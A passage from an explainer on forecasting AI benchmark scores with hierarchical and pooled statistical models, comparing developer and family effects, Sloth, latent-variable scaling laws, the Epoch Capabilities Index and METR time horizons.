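Gradual drift poorly describes a developer that suddenly adopts a new target. If d follows a heavy-tailed distribution, most changes are small and an occasional one is large. Alternatively, the forecaster can assume that the developer's releases fall into two groups, before and after a change at an unknown time. *A note on the Dirichlet process prior in Bayesian nonparametric inference* (Petrone and Raftery, 1997) considers data that are exchangeable within groups when the division into groups is unknown. Either approach needs more than one release from after the change.

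### Families within developers

Developers differ from each other, but so do the model families within a developer. A nested model includes both:

y = α + β·x + (developer effect) + (family effect) + e.

The last term now represents the individual release. In Amin's data, Anthropic's Opus models and its smaller models lie at different distances from the common line, so a single effect for Anthropic would fit neither group. In a nested model, the estimate for a new Opus release depends most on earlier Opus models, less on Anthropic's other models and least on other developers' models.

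Each level adds another spread to estimate. If a developer has only one family, its data can't show whether an unusual score belongs to the developer or to the family. This affects the forecast because only a developer effect should carry over to the next family. Prior distributions, which express assumptions about plausible values, can help. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which uses nested effects for AI agents, includes them to steady its estimates for levels with few members.

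### Estimating τ from a few developers

How far each developer's estimated slope moves towards the average depends on τ, which the forecaster has to estimate from the differences between developers. There are only about half a dozen leading developers. Even if six developers' slopes were known exactly and had a standard deviation of 0.1, a 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.06 to 0.25. With s = 0.1, the weight on a developer's own slope could then range from 0.28 to 0.86.

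In the example, this hardly matters for B, which is close to the threshold. Starting from its latest model, B would reach it in 2.4 to 3.0 months. It matters more for A, which has further to go. A's own slope is 0.1, and its forecast would range from 15 to 23 months.

In practice the slopes are uncertain too, which makes τ harder to estimate. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, notes that the data can never rule out a spread of zero, because apparent differences between groups could always be noise. Large values are also hard to exclude when there are few groups. He analyzed a study of coaching for a school admissions test at eight schools, using a flat prior, which treats all values of the spread as equally plausible. The estimates of the spread were mostly below 20 test points. When he used the same prior with only three of the schools,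 the estimates had a long tail of values too high to be reasonable.

Gelman generally recommends a flat prior, but not with fewer than about five groups, where it tends to overestimate the spread and so pool too little. For the three schools he used half of a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 25 points, which made very large values unlikely without excluding them. He later favoured half of a normal distribution with a scale of 1 (*How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, 2018). Whether that scale is suitable depends on the unit of measurement. A spread of 1 logit per ECI point would be implausibly large, so a forecaster should first express slopes per ten points or choose a smaller scale.

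With five or six developers, the choice of prior can noticeably change the forecast, so it would be sensible to publish results for several values of τ, as in the table for B. If τ is overestimated, the model comes close to fitting a separate line for each developer. *Multilevel linear models* argues that the model should do no worse than those separate lines.

### A developer with no data

If a developer has released no models, w is zero, and the best estimate of its line is the average line. The uncertainty is larger than for a known developer, because the new one's intercept and slope could be anywhere in the shared distribution. For a model c ECI points from the typical value, the standard deviation of the predicted logit is

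√(τ_a² + c²·τ_b² + σ²),

where τ_a and τ_b are the spreads of the intercepts and slopes, and σ is the scatter of individual models around their developer's line. The formula assumes that intercepts and slopes are uncorrelated and that the average line is known exactly.

In the radon data, once the model includes uranium, a new county is barely harder to predict than a known one, with a typical error of 0.78 instead of 0.76. Developers may differ more than counties do, and the c² term makes differences in their slopes matter more further from the data. If τ_a is 0.5, τ_b is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, the standard deviation for a new developer is 1.16 logits at 10 points above the typical ECI. Where the average line predicts a score of 50%, the 95% range for that developer runs from 9% to 91%. For a developer whose own line is well known and also predicts 50%, the range would run from 36% to 64%.

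Even this wide range depends on assuming that the new developer is exchangeable with the existing ones. That is reasonable for another company building general-purpose models, but not for one founded to build hacking tools.

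## What have hierarchical models found in AI benchmark data?

Statistical models predict benchmark scores much more accurately when they let families of AI models differ. In the most direct comparison, a single line for all families missed the scores of held-out models by an average of 14 percentage points, and giving each family its own intercept reduced the average error to 5 points. But these results come mostly from open models, whose weights anyone can download, and from predicting the scores of a family's larger models from those of its smaller ones. A forecast of dangerous capabilities usually concerns a closed model from a family that doesn't exist yet, and the developer may have new training targets by then.

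### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how performance grows with the resources that go into training. Researchers usually estimate one by training several sizes of model with the same recipe, which is expensive. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, estimated theirs from models that other people had already released. They collected benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families and reduced them to a few principal components, which they treated as measures of capability. For a model in family f, each component follows the line

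capability = θ_f × log(compute) + ν_f,

where θ_f is the family's slope and ν_f is its intercept. A second equation uses these capabilities to predict the model's performance on some other task, in logits. Its coefficients are the same for every family.

In Ruan and colleagues' data, the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three for about 97%. Epoch AI's later analysis attributed only about half of the variance to the first component, but it used more varied benchmarks and its table had many gaps, while Ruan and colleagues' table was missing less than 1% of its scores. Within families, the first component followed the compute line closely, with an R² (the share of variance that a line explains) above 0.9. This high R² is weaker evidence than it seems, because open families typically come in only three to five sizes, and a line will fit a few steadily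 rising points well.

The second equation is a pooled regression, except that it describes each model with several numbers instead of one. This gives it some protection against differences in developers' training targets. For instance, programming tests weigh heavily in the third component, so a family that specialises in code, such as StarCoder, can have a high value on that component and ordinary values on the others. The equation accounts for this specialisation without using the developer's name. The protection covers only abilities that the original benchmarks measure. If a developer trained its models for hacking and none of the benchmarks tested hacking, no component would reflect that training.

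Ruan and colleagues tested the second equation by fitting it to weaker models and predicting the performance of stronger ones. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on agentic tasks, and found that programming ability mattered most. Using only models weaker than Llama 2 7B, they predicted results on tasks where performance seems to jump suddenly at a certain scale. They also predicted how much writing out their reasoning would help stronger models.

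A pooled relationship can therefore hold well beyond the models used to estimate it. However, these tests held out models by strength, rather than one developer at a time as Amin's later test did, so they don't measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by ignoring a developer's profile.

### Family intercepts with shared slopes

To estimate both a slope and an intercept for a new family, a forecaster needs scores from several of its models. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, reduced this requirement to a single model by letting only the intercept vary. They assumed that a few underlying skills, such as reasoning and instruction following, determine all the scores. For a model in family f, skill k is

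skill = α_fk + β_k1·log(s) + β_k2·log(t) + β_k3·log(s)·log(t),

where s is the model's number of parameters and t is the amount of text in its training data. The intercept α_fk measures how efficiently the family turns these resources into the skill. The β coefficients are the same for all families, and so are the weights that convert skills into scores on 12 benchmarks.

Modeling benchmark scores through shared skills takes fewer parameters, because a new family adds one parameter for each skill instead of one for each benchmark. With 30 families and three skills, Sloth has 159 parameters, while a regression on compute with a separate intercept for each family on each of the 12 benchmarks has 396.

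In their main test, Maia Polo and colleagues removed all but the smallest model of one family from the data and predicted the scores of its larger models. The table shows the average error on six benchmarks, in percentage points, for the version with three skills:

| Family | Same intercept for all families | Family's own intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Code Llama | 14.4 | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 14.9 | 9.5 |
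| Qwen2 | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 6.1 | 1.7 |

A pooled regression on compute alone was less accurate still, with errors of 9.8 points for Qwen2 and 11.0 for Yi 1.5.

The two families with the largest errors in the middle column are the two that their developers trained for programming, even though none of the six benchmarks tests programming. The likely explanation is that a model trained largely on code learns less about other subjects than one would expect from its size and data. A training target can therefore bias a pooled forecast of the abilities a developer neglects, as well as of the one it pursues.

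A family intercept doesn't always help. For one of the 19 families in this test, the error rose from 1.5 points with the common intercept to 7.6 with the family's own. Sloth estimated that family's intercept from the scores of its smallest model alone and used the estimate without adjustment. A hierarchical model would have moved it towards the average of the other families.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran a version of the test that kept the family's two smallest models in the data, which let them fit a regression on compute with a separate slope and intercept for each family. For Falcon, that regression was off by 20.3 points, compared with 5.2 for Sloth with two skills and a shared slope. For Qwen2, the errors were 18.5 and 5.9 points. Two small models give a very poor estimate of their family's slope. Sharing the slope may not account for the whole improvement, since Sloth also separates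 size from training data and uses a more flexible curve.

On some benchmarks, Sloth predicted about as well with one intercept for all families as with separate ones, so a single law may be enough there, at least for the open families in the data. Maia Polo and colleagues had to drop the family intercepts for AgentBench, a test of agentic work, because they had so few scores that separate intercepts would have fitted the noise. This is unfortunate for forecasters, because agentic work is one of the abilities developers now target most heavily.

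### Family effects from a shared distribution

Sloth estimates each family's intercept separately, so it lacks the shared distribution that defines a hierarchical model. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) kept Sloth's equation for skills but partially pooled the intercepts, treating them as random draws from a normal distribution common to all families. They kept the slopes the same for all families and left family-specific slopes to future work.

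Their data cover 285 models from 170 families, an average of fewer than two per family. They chose four skills and tied each to a benchmark that mainly measures it: MATH for mathematics, IFEval for instruction following, HellaSwag for common sense and BIG-Bench Hard for logic and language puzzles. The shared distribution includes the correlations between a family's intercepts for different skills. The correlation between mathematics and puzzles is above 0.5, so a family's high score in mathematics is some evidence that it will also do well on puzzles.

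Cai and colleagues compared several methods on the same held-out models. The errors are again in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Compute only | Compute and family intercept | Sloth, three skills | Cai and colleagues, four skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 14.2 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| IFEval | 19.7 | 6.4 | 12.5 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 9.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 9.5 |
| GPQA | 22.7 | 4.1 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| MATH | 7.9 | 8.2 | 9.8 | 3.4 |
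| Winogrande (common sense) | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 1.2 |

Adding a family intercept to the pooled regression cut the average error by two thirds. Part of that gain comes from GPQA and MuSR, where the pooled regression had surprisingly large errors of 23 and 26 points. Scores on both benchmarks are only loosely related to model size, so a flat line might have done better. Across the other ten benchmarks, the simple average error still fell from 10.4 points to 4.4.

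Cai and colleagues write that they excluded the test models' families from the training data for this test, but a method can't estimate a family's intercept without any scores from that family. The smaller models of each family presumably stayed in the training data, as they did in the paper's other test.

The simplest method with a family term had the lowest average error, and the method of Cai and colleagues, which uses a shared distribution, did slightly worse than Sloth. This isn't a fair test of partial pooling, because their method also compresses 12 benchmarks into four skills and makes stronger assumptions about how scores vary than the simple one does. They wanted a model that is easier to interpret and gives uncertainty ranges. The comparison does show that including some kind of family term matters far more than which kind.

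The family intercept did not reduce the error on MATH, which was 7.9 points without it and 8.2 with it. This may be because small models solve almost none of these hard problems, so their scores give little information about how larger models in the same family will do. Forecasts of dangerous capabilities may have the same problem, since the early models in a family often fail nearly every task on a difficult test.

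### Prediction intervals

Cai and colleagues calculated 95% prediction intervals for ten models, including Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, from data that included smaller models in the same families. They report that nearly all the scores fell inside the intervals, but don't give a percentage. Even an exact percentage would be hard to interpret, because the prediction errors for a model's 12 scores tend to be in the same direction.

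Most of the intervals' width came from the scatter of individual scores around the fitted curve, and little from uncertainty about the curve's parameters, so more data on the same families would hardly narrow them. The intervals were widest for GPQA and MuSR, which is reassuring because size predicts performance least well on those two benchmarks.

The method's uncertainty ranges for its own parameters are less dependable. Cai and colleagues simulated data with known parameters and counted how often a 95% interval contained the true value. The intervals for the slopes did so between 91% and 100% of the time. For the benchmarks' intercepts, which represent how easy each benchmark is, the rate was as low as 53% and tended to fall as the number of families rose from 100 to 200. This can happen when an estimate is slightly biased, because more data narrows the interval around the wrong value.

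The number of families also overstates how much independent information the real data contain. Cai and colleagues count each fine-tuned version of a model as a separate family because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict, so dozens of the 170 families are descendants of Meta's Llama 3 or Google's Gemma 2. Descendants of the same model share most of their training, but the statistical model treats their intercepts as independent. This makes estimates of how much families vary look more certain than they are.

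### Instruction tuning as a training target

Sloth and its successor both include a comparison similar to a developer changing its target, although neither follows a developer that does so. Many developers release a base model along with a version they have trained further to follow instructions. The two versions have the same size and pretraining data, so any difference between them appears in the intercepts.

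Maia Polo and colleagues found that this training raised the instruction-following skill in every family they compared. It changed that skill much more than differences in size and training data did. Its effect on knowledge was mixed, and reasoning improved in some families and declined in others. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern in Yi 1.5, where the chat version was clearly better than the base version at following instructions but nearly the same in other skills.

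In these cases, a training target produced a jump in one skill and left the others mostly unchanged. That fits the contingent explanation of general capability, in which developers have to work on each ability separately. But instruction following may be unusually easy to add this way. Cai and colleagues estimate that its coefficients for size and training data are less than half those for mathematics, so it depends relatively little on the resources that improve everything else. A jump in hacking or virology might require greater general capability.

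These results also can't show whether a target changes a developer's slope, because both methods assume that it doesn't. Cai and colleagues suggest that base and further-trained models may gain differently from extra parameters or data. If so, a method with shared slopes would record part of the difference as a jump, and its forecast errors would grow as models get larger.

### Four kinds of capability instead of one

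A four-axis version of the ECI from September 2026 applies similar ideas to closed models as well as open ones. It builds on Alexander Barry's Bayesian version of the index, in which every capability estimate comes with a range of plausible values. Each model has four abilities, a₁ to a₄, and its expected score on benchmark b is

g_b + (1 − g_b) × σ(λ_b1·a₁ + λ_b2·a₂ + λ_b3·a₃ + λ_b4·a₄ − d_b).

Here g_b is the score from random guessing, d_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and each λ is the weight of one ability on that benchmark. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. The data also include groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts, so the index can estimate when AI models reach human levels.

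This version needs many benchmark scores but no figures for compute or model size. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. At first, repeated runs of the fitting procedure produced different sets of abilities that explained the data equally well. The runs produced the same four abilities only after two further assumptions were added.

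The first assumption orders the human groups, so that experts are at least as good as non-experts at everything. The second is that each release in a family of successive models, such as Claude Opus or OpenAI's main GPT models, is likely to be better than the one before, by an amount that grows with the time between them. Strong evidence can override this expectation. In a test that predicted each score from all the others, these two assumptions improved the measure of predictive accuracy by about 107 (±18). The gain over a single axis was much larger, about 1,000 (±33).

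The second figure overstates how much AI models differ from one another. Most people find the abstract puzzles easy and the graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while many AI models show the reverse pattern. A single axis cannot represent both patterns, so much of the advantage of four axes may come from separating people from AI models rather than OpenAI's models from Anthropic's.

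Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs gave different human levels from the other six, mainly in agentic work. The results for leading AI models were the same in all ten, but the forecast dates differed because they also depend on the human levels. In the six runs that agreed, AI models are forecast to pass a committee of experts at agentic work by mid-2027. In the other four, the human levels are lower, and AI models are about to pass all of them. The best models are above the average person at puzzles in the six runs but below in the other four. These differences shift the forecast dates by a few months to years.

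The family assumption is also less reliable when developers change their targets. Suppose a developer moves its effort from mathematics to coding, and its next model has no scores on mathematics tests. The index will usually still estimate an improvement in mathematics, because it assumes that later releases tend to be better. Something similar has happened with the older question-answering tests, which few developers still run. Estimates for recent models on the question-answering axis come mostly from the assumptions, so the forecasts leave that axis out.

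### What public data leave out

Sloth and the model of Cai and colleagues both require an AI model's size and the amount of its training data, and developers of closed models rarely publish either. To measure this gap, Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 AI systems released up to August 2026 and counted how many have both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person.

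| Available data | Closed systems | Open-weight systems |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and time horizon | 7 | 0 |
| Compute only | 1 | 35 |
| Time horizon only | 19 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 35 |

Only seven systems have both. If they came from three developers, fitting a separate line for each developer would use six parameters and leave one degree of freedom for estimating how much scores scatter around the lines. Partial pooling would still produce an answer, but it would depend mostly on the forecaster's prior assumptions.

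The gaps are also systematic. Every open-weight system in the audit has a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed ones have none, including all those from 2026. A forecaster who dropped the incomplete rows would be applying results from older closed systems to new ones. Costa's systems are a selected sample of releases, so the exact proportions would differ in another sample.

A hierarchical model can't fill this kind of gap, because the data are missing for the entire category of recent closed models. Open models can substitute for them only if both follow the same relationship between compute and capability. The table has no open-weight systems, so it can't be used to check this.

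Costa also found that a new version of a test can change its scale. Seven systems have time horizons from both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's test. If one system's horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it was about 2.3 times the other's on version 1.1 (a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39). A forecaster who combined the two versions without adjusting for this could mistake the change for a difference between developers. If one developer's results came mainly from version 1.1, its trend would look about 20% steeper than that of a rival measured on version 1.0.

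Finally, most of the data come from METR's programme, which produced 52 of the audit's 71 quantitative results (excluding release dates and similar records). If METR's tasks happen to suit one developer's models, that developer will seem to have a lead in all 52 results. Fitting the results more carefully won't reveal this error, so detecting it would require a second set of tests.

An index such as the ECI needs no compute figures, but it still depends on who tests which models. If developers mostly publish scores from benchmarks on which their models do well, forecasters will see distorted capability profiles.

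### From families to developers

None of the four statistical models described above has a term for the developer. *AI Cartography* groups AI models by contributor, but most of this research groups them by family. The difference matters because a forecast for a year or two ahead is usually about a family that nobody has released yet.

The method of Cai and colleagues, for example, treats Qwen, Qwen 1.5 and Qwen2 as three unrelated families. Even if all three had been unusually good at mathematics, it would predict an average intercept for Alibaba's next family. A developer term would carry part of that strength forward, which would improve the forecast if Alibaba kept the same training target and worsen it if Alibaba dropped that target. The published error of about 5 points doesn't apply to a new family, because it depends on having already seen a smaller model from the same family. Without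 one, the forecaster's situation is closer to that of the pooled regression, which had an error of 14 points.

Today's closed models are also harder to group into families than the open ones in these datasets. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, these models have the same number of parameters and nearly the same pretraining data. An equation like Sloth's would predict the same score for all of them if they were treated as one family, although they differ greatly in ability. Treating each as a separate family would let the intercepts fit those differences, but only after the scores were known, and the intercepts wouldn't help predict the next model.

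A related problem arises when a developer changes its target within a family, because all these methods except the four-axis index assume that a family's intercept is constant. Suppose a family's first two models lie on the common line, and the next two, which follow a new target, lie 1 logit above it. The estimated intercept would be about half a logit above the line, or less with partial pooling. If the jump is permanent, the prediction for the fifth model will be at least half a logit too low. At a slope of 0.1 logits per ECI point and a pace of 14 points a year, that error makes the forecast date more than four months too late.

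A test that matched the forecaster's problem would hide all of a developer's models after a certain date and predict its next family from the earlier ones. It could compare a pooled regression, one with developer terms, and one in which those terms drift over time. The comparison would show whether a developer's past strengths predict its future ones, which the tests on larger models from families already in the data do not show. The leaderboard data that Cai and colleagues used already contain several generations of open models from Alibaba and Meta, so a small version of this test would need no new measurements.

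## When do pooled forecasts work despite these differences?

Pooling works best for forecasting the general capability of the most capable model, whoever trains it. Epoch AI's frontier trend, for example, has no term for the developer, yet it was never off by more than about two months of progress over nearly two years of record-setting releases.

### The frontier trend

Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the 13 reasoning models that set an ECI record when they came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI trained ten of these models, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. The line rises by 14 points a year, and none of the 13 models is more than 2.2 points from it, which is about the uncertainty in a single model's score. A separate line through the ten models that set records among non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year.

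The line was fitted to those 13 models, so its close fit to them doesn't show that it can predict anything. Two later releases are a better test. The line gives about 166 for September 2026, and Barry and Lee reported a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. It gives 168 for 9 November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174 for the next record. Claude Fable 5.2 came out that day and scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

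Fable 5.2 was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and at the edge of the interval. Some of the gap may come from Epoch AI's switch to a Bayesian method, which moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about a point on average. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September to 169 by November. Bogaart and colleagues also caution that Fable 5.2 is one data point.

### Do developers advance at the same rate?

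A line through the record holders could hide large differences between developers, because it leaves out every model that didn't set a record. A rough check is to take one early and one late model from each developer in Epoch AI's data and divide the gain in ECI by the time between them:

| Developer | Early model (ECI) | Late model (ECI) | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1, December 2024 (142.7) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 14.1 |
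| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 17.3 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 (135.2) | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 (157.1) | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 (133.1) | V4 Pro, August 2026 (155.2) | 13.5 |

Anthropic's slope is about 3 points a year steeper than OpenAI's. If the errors in the scores are independent, the published intervals imply a 90% margin of about 4 points on that difference, so the true difference could easily be zero.

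The slopes depend just as much on which models they start and end with. OpenAI's rises to 15.6 if it starts from o1-mini, which came out three months before o1. Anthropic's falls to 15.6 if it ends with Claude Opus 5, which came out six weeks after Fable 5 and scored a point lower. DeepSeek's falls from 13.5 to 9.9 if it starts from R1, which came out less than a month after V3.

These numbers give no good reason to fit a separate trend in general capability to each developer. But they cover only the first step of a forecast, predicting the ECI from the date. Developers can advance at the same rate on the ECI while their models differ in a particular ability.

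### How reasoning training spread

Reasoning training began as one developer's target. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, and three competitors had strong reasoning models of their own within about six months. The table compares each developer's reasoning model with its best non-reasoning model up to then:

| Developer | Non-reasoning model (ECI) | Reasoning model (ECI) | Release of reasoning model | Gain |
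|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (129.4) | o1 (142.7) | 17 December 2024 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek | V3 (133.1) | R1 (139.7) | 20 January 2025 | 6.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (141.8) | 24 February 2025 | 7.5 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash (135.8) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (144.6) | 31 March 2025 | 8.8 |

DeepSeek's gain is the clearest measure of what the training added, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and released it 25 days later. Google's gain also reflects other improvements, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was a new generation. An earlier Google reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, scored only one point higher than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash released the previous month.

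Just before OpenAI previewed o1, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 2.8 points of each other. The range had grown to 8.4 points when the full o1 came out in December, but it was back to 2.8 by the end of March. A forecaster who gave OpenAI its own intercept in December and assumed the lead would last would have been wrong by spring, because imitation had restored the common level that a pooled regression assumes.

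But no trend fitted before o1 would have predicted the new level. Extended to June 2026, Epoch AI's line for non-reasoning models reaches about 144, while Fable 5 scored 162. Even that line includes some hindsight, because half of its ten models came out after the preview of o1. The five record holders from before the preview improved by only 2.3 points a year, which would have put the frontier at about 133. The error came from extending an old trend through a change in training methods, and letting the trend differ by developer would not have helped, since no developer's earlier releases gave any sign of the change.

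### Did Anthropic speed up later?

Other developers may have reached o1's level of capability before they began improving as fast as OpenAI. In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist argued in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that the 2024 acceleration happened only at OpenAI, which then led for so long that its trend was nearly the same as the frontier trend. On this account, Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025.

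METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal information to examine that later change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the main finding as progress about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

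nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic was getting the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI had got a year earlier. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up, its speed-up is no reason to expect one elsewhere. If AI research assistance caused it, other developers with equally capable models should speed up too.

The size of the change depends on which models the forecaster includes. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several selections of models. One version that fitted well had a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic gained 22 points a year from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 to Fable 5, or 16 if the period ends with Claude Opus 4.8, released twelve days before Fable 5.

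OpenAI's models seem to have sped up at about the same time:

| Developer | Before autumn 2025 (points per year) | After autumn 2025 (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 9.5 (o1 to GPT-5 Pro) | 21 (GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 8.6 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 22 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5) |

This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI having accelerated only in 2024, and it makes the two developers look more alike. However, the difference between the periods is probably overstated, because GPT-5 Pro scored barely higher than GPT-5. Dividing OpenAI's releases at GPT-5 instead gives 11.5 points a year before and 16.5 after.

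### Forecasts for early 2026

The best published test of pooled forecasts of particular abilities is still by Pimpale and colleagues, who compared six methods. Each predicts a score from compute or release date, either directly or through an intermediate measure (Elo or the first principal component).

They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by pretending to be in the past. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. Only models at the frontier counted towards the root-mean-square error:

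| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Through Elo | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through the first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

An error of 8 to 10 percentage points is good for a method that ignores the developer. But some of the test periods were only two months long, and Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts. The six benchmarks also consist mostly of questions and short problems, while their published forecasts are about agentic work.

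Forecasts made in early 2025 put SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026 at 54% with simple tools and 87% with the best available ones. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* reports that the best scores rose from the low 70s to nearly 80% in November 2025. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* lists 80.9% and then 87.6% as successive Claude records, without dates. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% in February 2026, so the best score in January was probably about 81%, which is 6 points below the forecast for the best tools.

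The forecast date for 90% was March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The 93.9% score appears in a review of a model that Anthropic released in June, so a Claude model probably passed 90% by about the middle of the year. The error is small for a forecast made a year ahead, over a period when reasoning models arrived.

The forecast for Cybench was 55% with simple tools and 66% with the best ones by January 2026. Claude Mythos Preview passed 90% at least eight months before the forecast date of December. The same method, applied to the same general trend, slightly overestimated progress in coding and greatly underestimated it in hacking. An error in the general trend alone would have pushed both forecasts in the same direction, so the relationship between general capability and at least one of the two abilities must have changed.

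Their third benchmark, RE-Bench, tests machine-learning research. They forecast a score of 0.73 in January 2026 and a score of 1, the level of a human expert, in December 2026. The 95% interval for reaching 1 runs from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

### A test for acceleration

A pooled forecast depends on whether the common trend continues in a straight line. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a mathematics benchmark index and an index built from WeirdML.

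Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a finite date, and judged them by how well they predicted the next six months from earlier data. On every measure except WeirdML, separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test is good evidence that progress sped up but can't determine the exact growth rate.

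The timing is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the preview of o1, and a smaller acceleration in METR's time horizons to October.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line fitted its scores best. On this test, models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI notes that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on these conditions. The other measures lean towards mathematics and programming, which developers have targeted because a computer can check the answers. The acceleration may therefore be smaller for abilities that are harder to check.

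This shows a weakness of pooling that is unrelated to differences between developers. If WeirdML scores kept rising at the same rate while the ECI's pace more than doubled, each extra ECI point came with less than half as much progress on WeirdML as before. A regression of WeirdML on ECI, fitted to older models, would overpredict the scores of every developer's newer models. A training target shared by all developers can therefore distort forecasts of an ability that no developer trains for. The evidence is limited because the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before reasoning training.

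### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is another widely used pooled measure. A March 2026 note from METR gives the formula behind it. The probability that a model completes a task that takes a person time t is

σ(β × (log h − log t)),

where h is the model's 50% time horizon and β determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, using about 230 tasks. The length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is then h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes.

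The note examines how much these estimates depend on reasonable choices:

| Choice | Effect on the time horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of two in either direction |
| Shape of the curve | 50% horizon up to 35% shorter and 80% horizon up to twice as long, for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 50% horizon 40% shorter for Opus 4.6, and usually within 5% to 10% for others |
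| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 50% horizon perhaps 30% shorter for the best models, though anything from 0% to 60% is possible |

The last three mostly affect the newest models, which can already do nearly all the tasks, so changing one of them alters the slope of the trend as well as its level. The problem has probably grown since March. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

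The effect of the public tasks came mostly from RE-Bench. On four of its five tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on similar problems elsewhere. With so few tasks, a forecaster can't tell whether the jump is a real strength in one developer's model or a sign of how much a few tasks can matter.

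The note also contains direct evidence for pooling. METR compared fitting a separate slope, β, for each model with partial pooling and with using one value for all models. To test each approach, it left out a group of similar tasks, refitted the curve and predicted the model's results on that group. Predictions improved steadily as METR pulled the separate values closer together and were best when all models shared one value, so separate slopes added more noise than information.

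The shared slope reduces the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to a little over 8. This slope describes how success falls with task length, which may vary less between models than the effect of a training target does. Even so, the test is a reason not to give every model or developer its own parameters merely because they might differ.

### When one curve is enough

Pooling is most reliable for a broad index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If a developer moves effort from mathematics to coding, its gains and losses partly cancel out in the ECI, but not in a forecast of coding alone. However, a broad index is less closely related to any particular practical use of a model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two with the highest ECI, tasks from its own staff's work, and that none met the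 standard for an employee.

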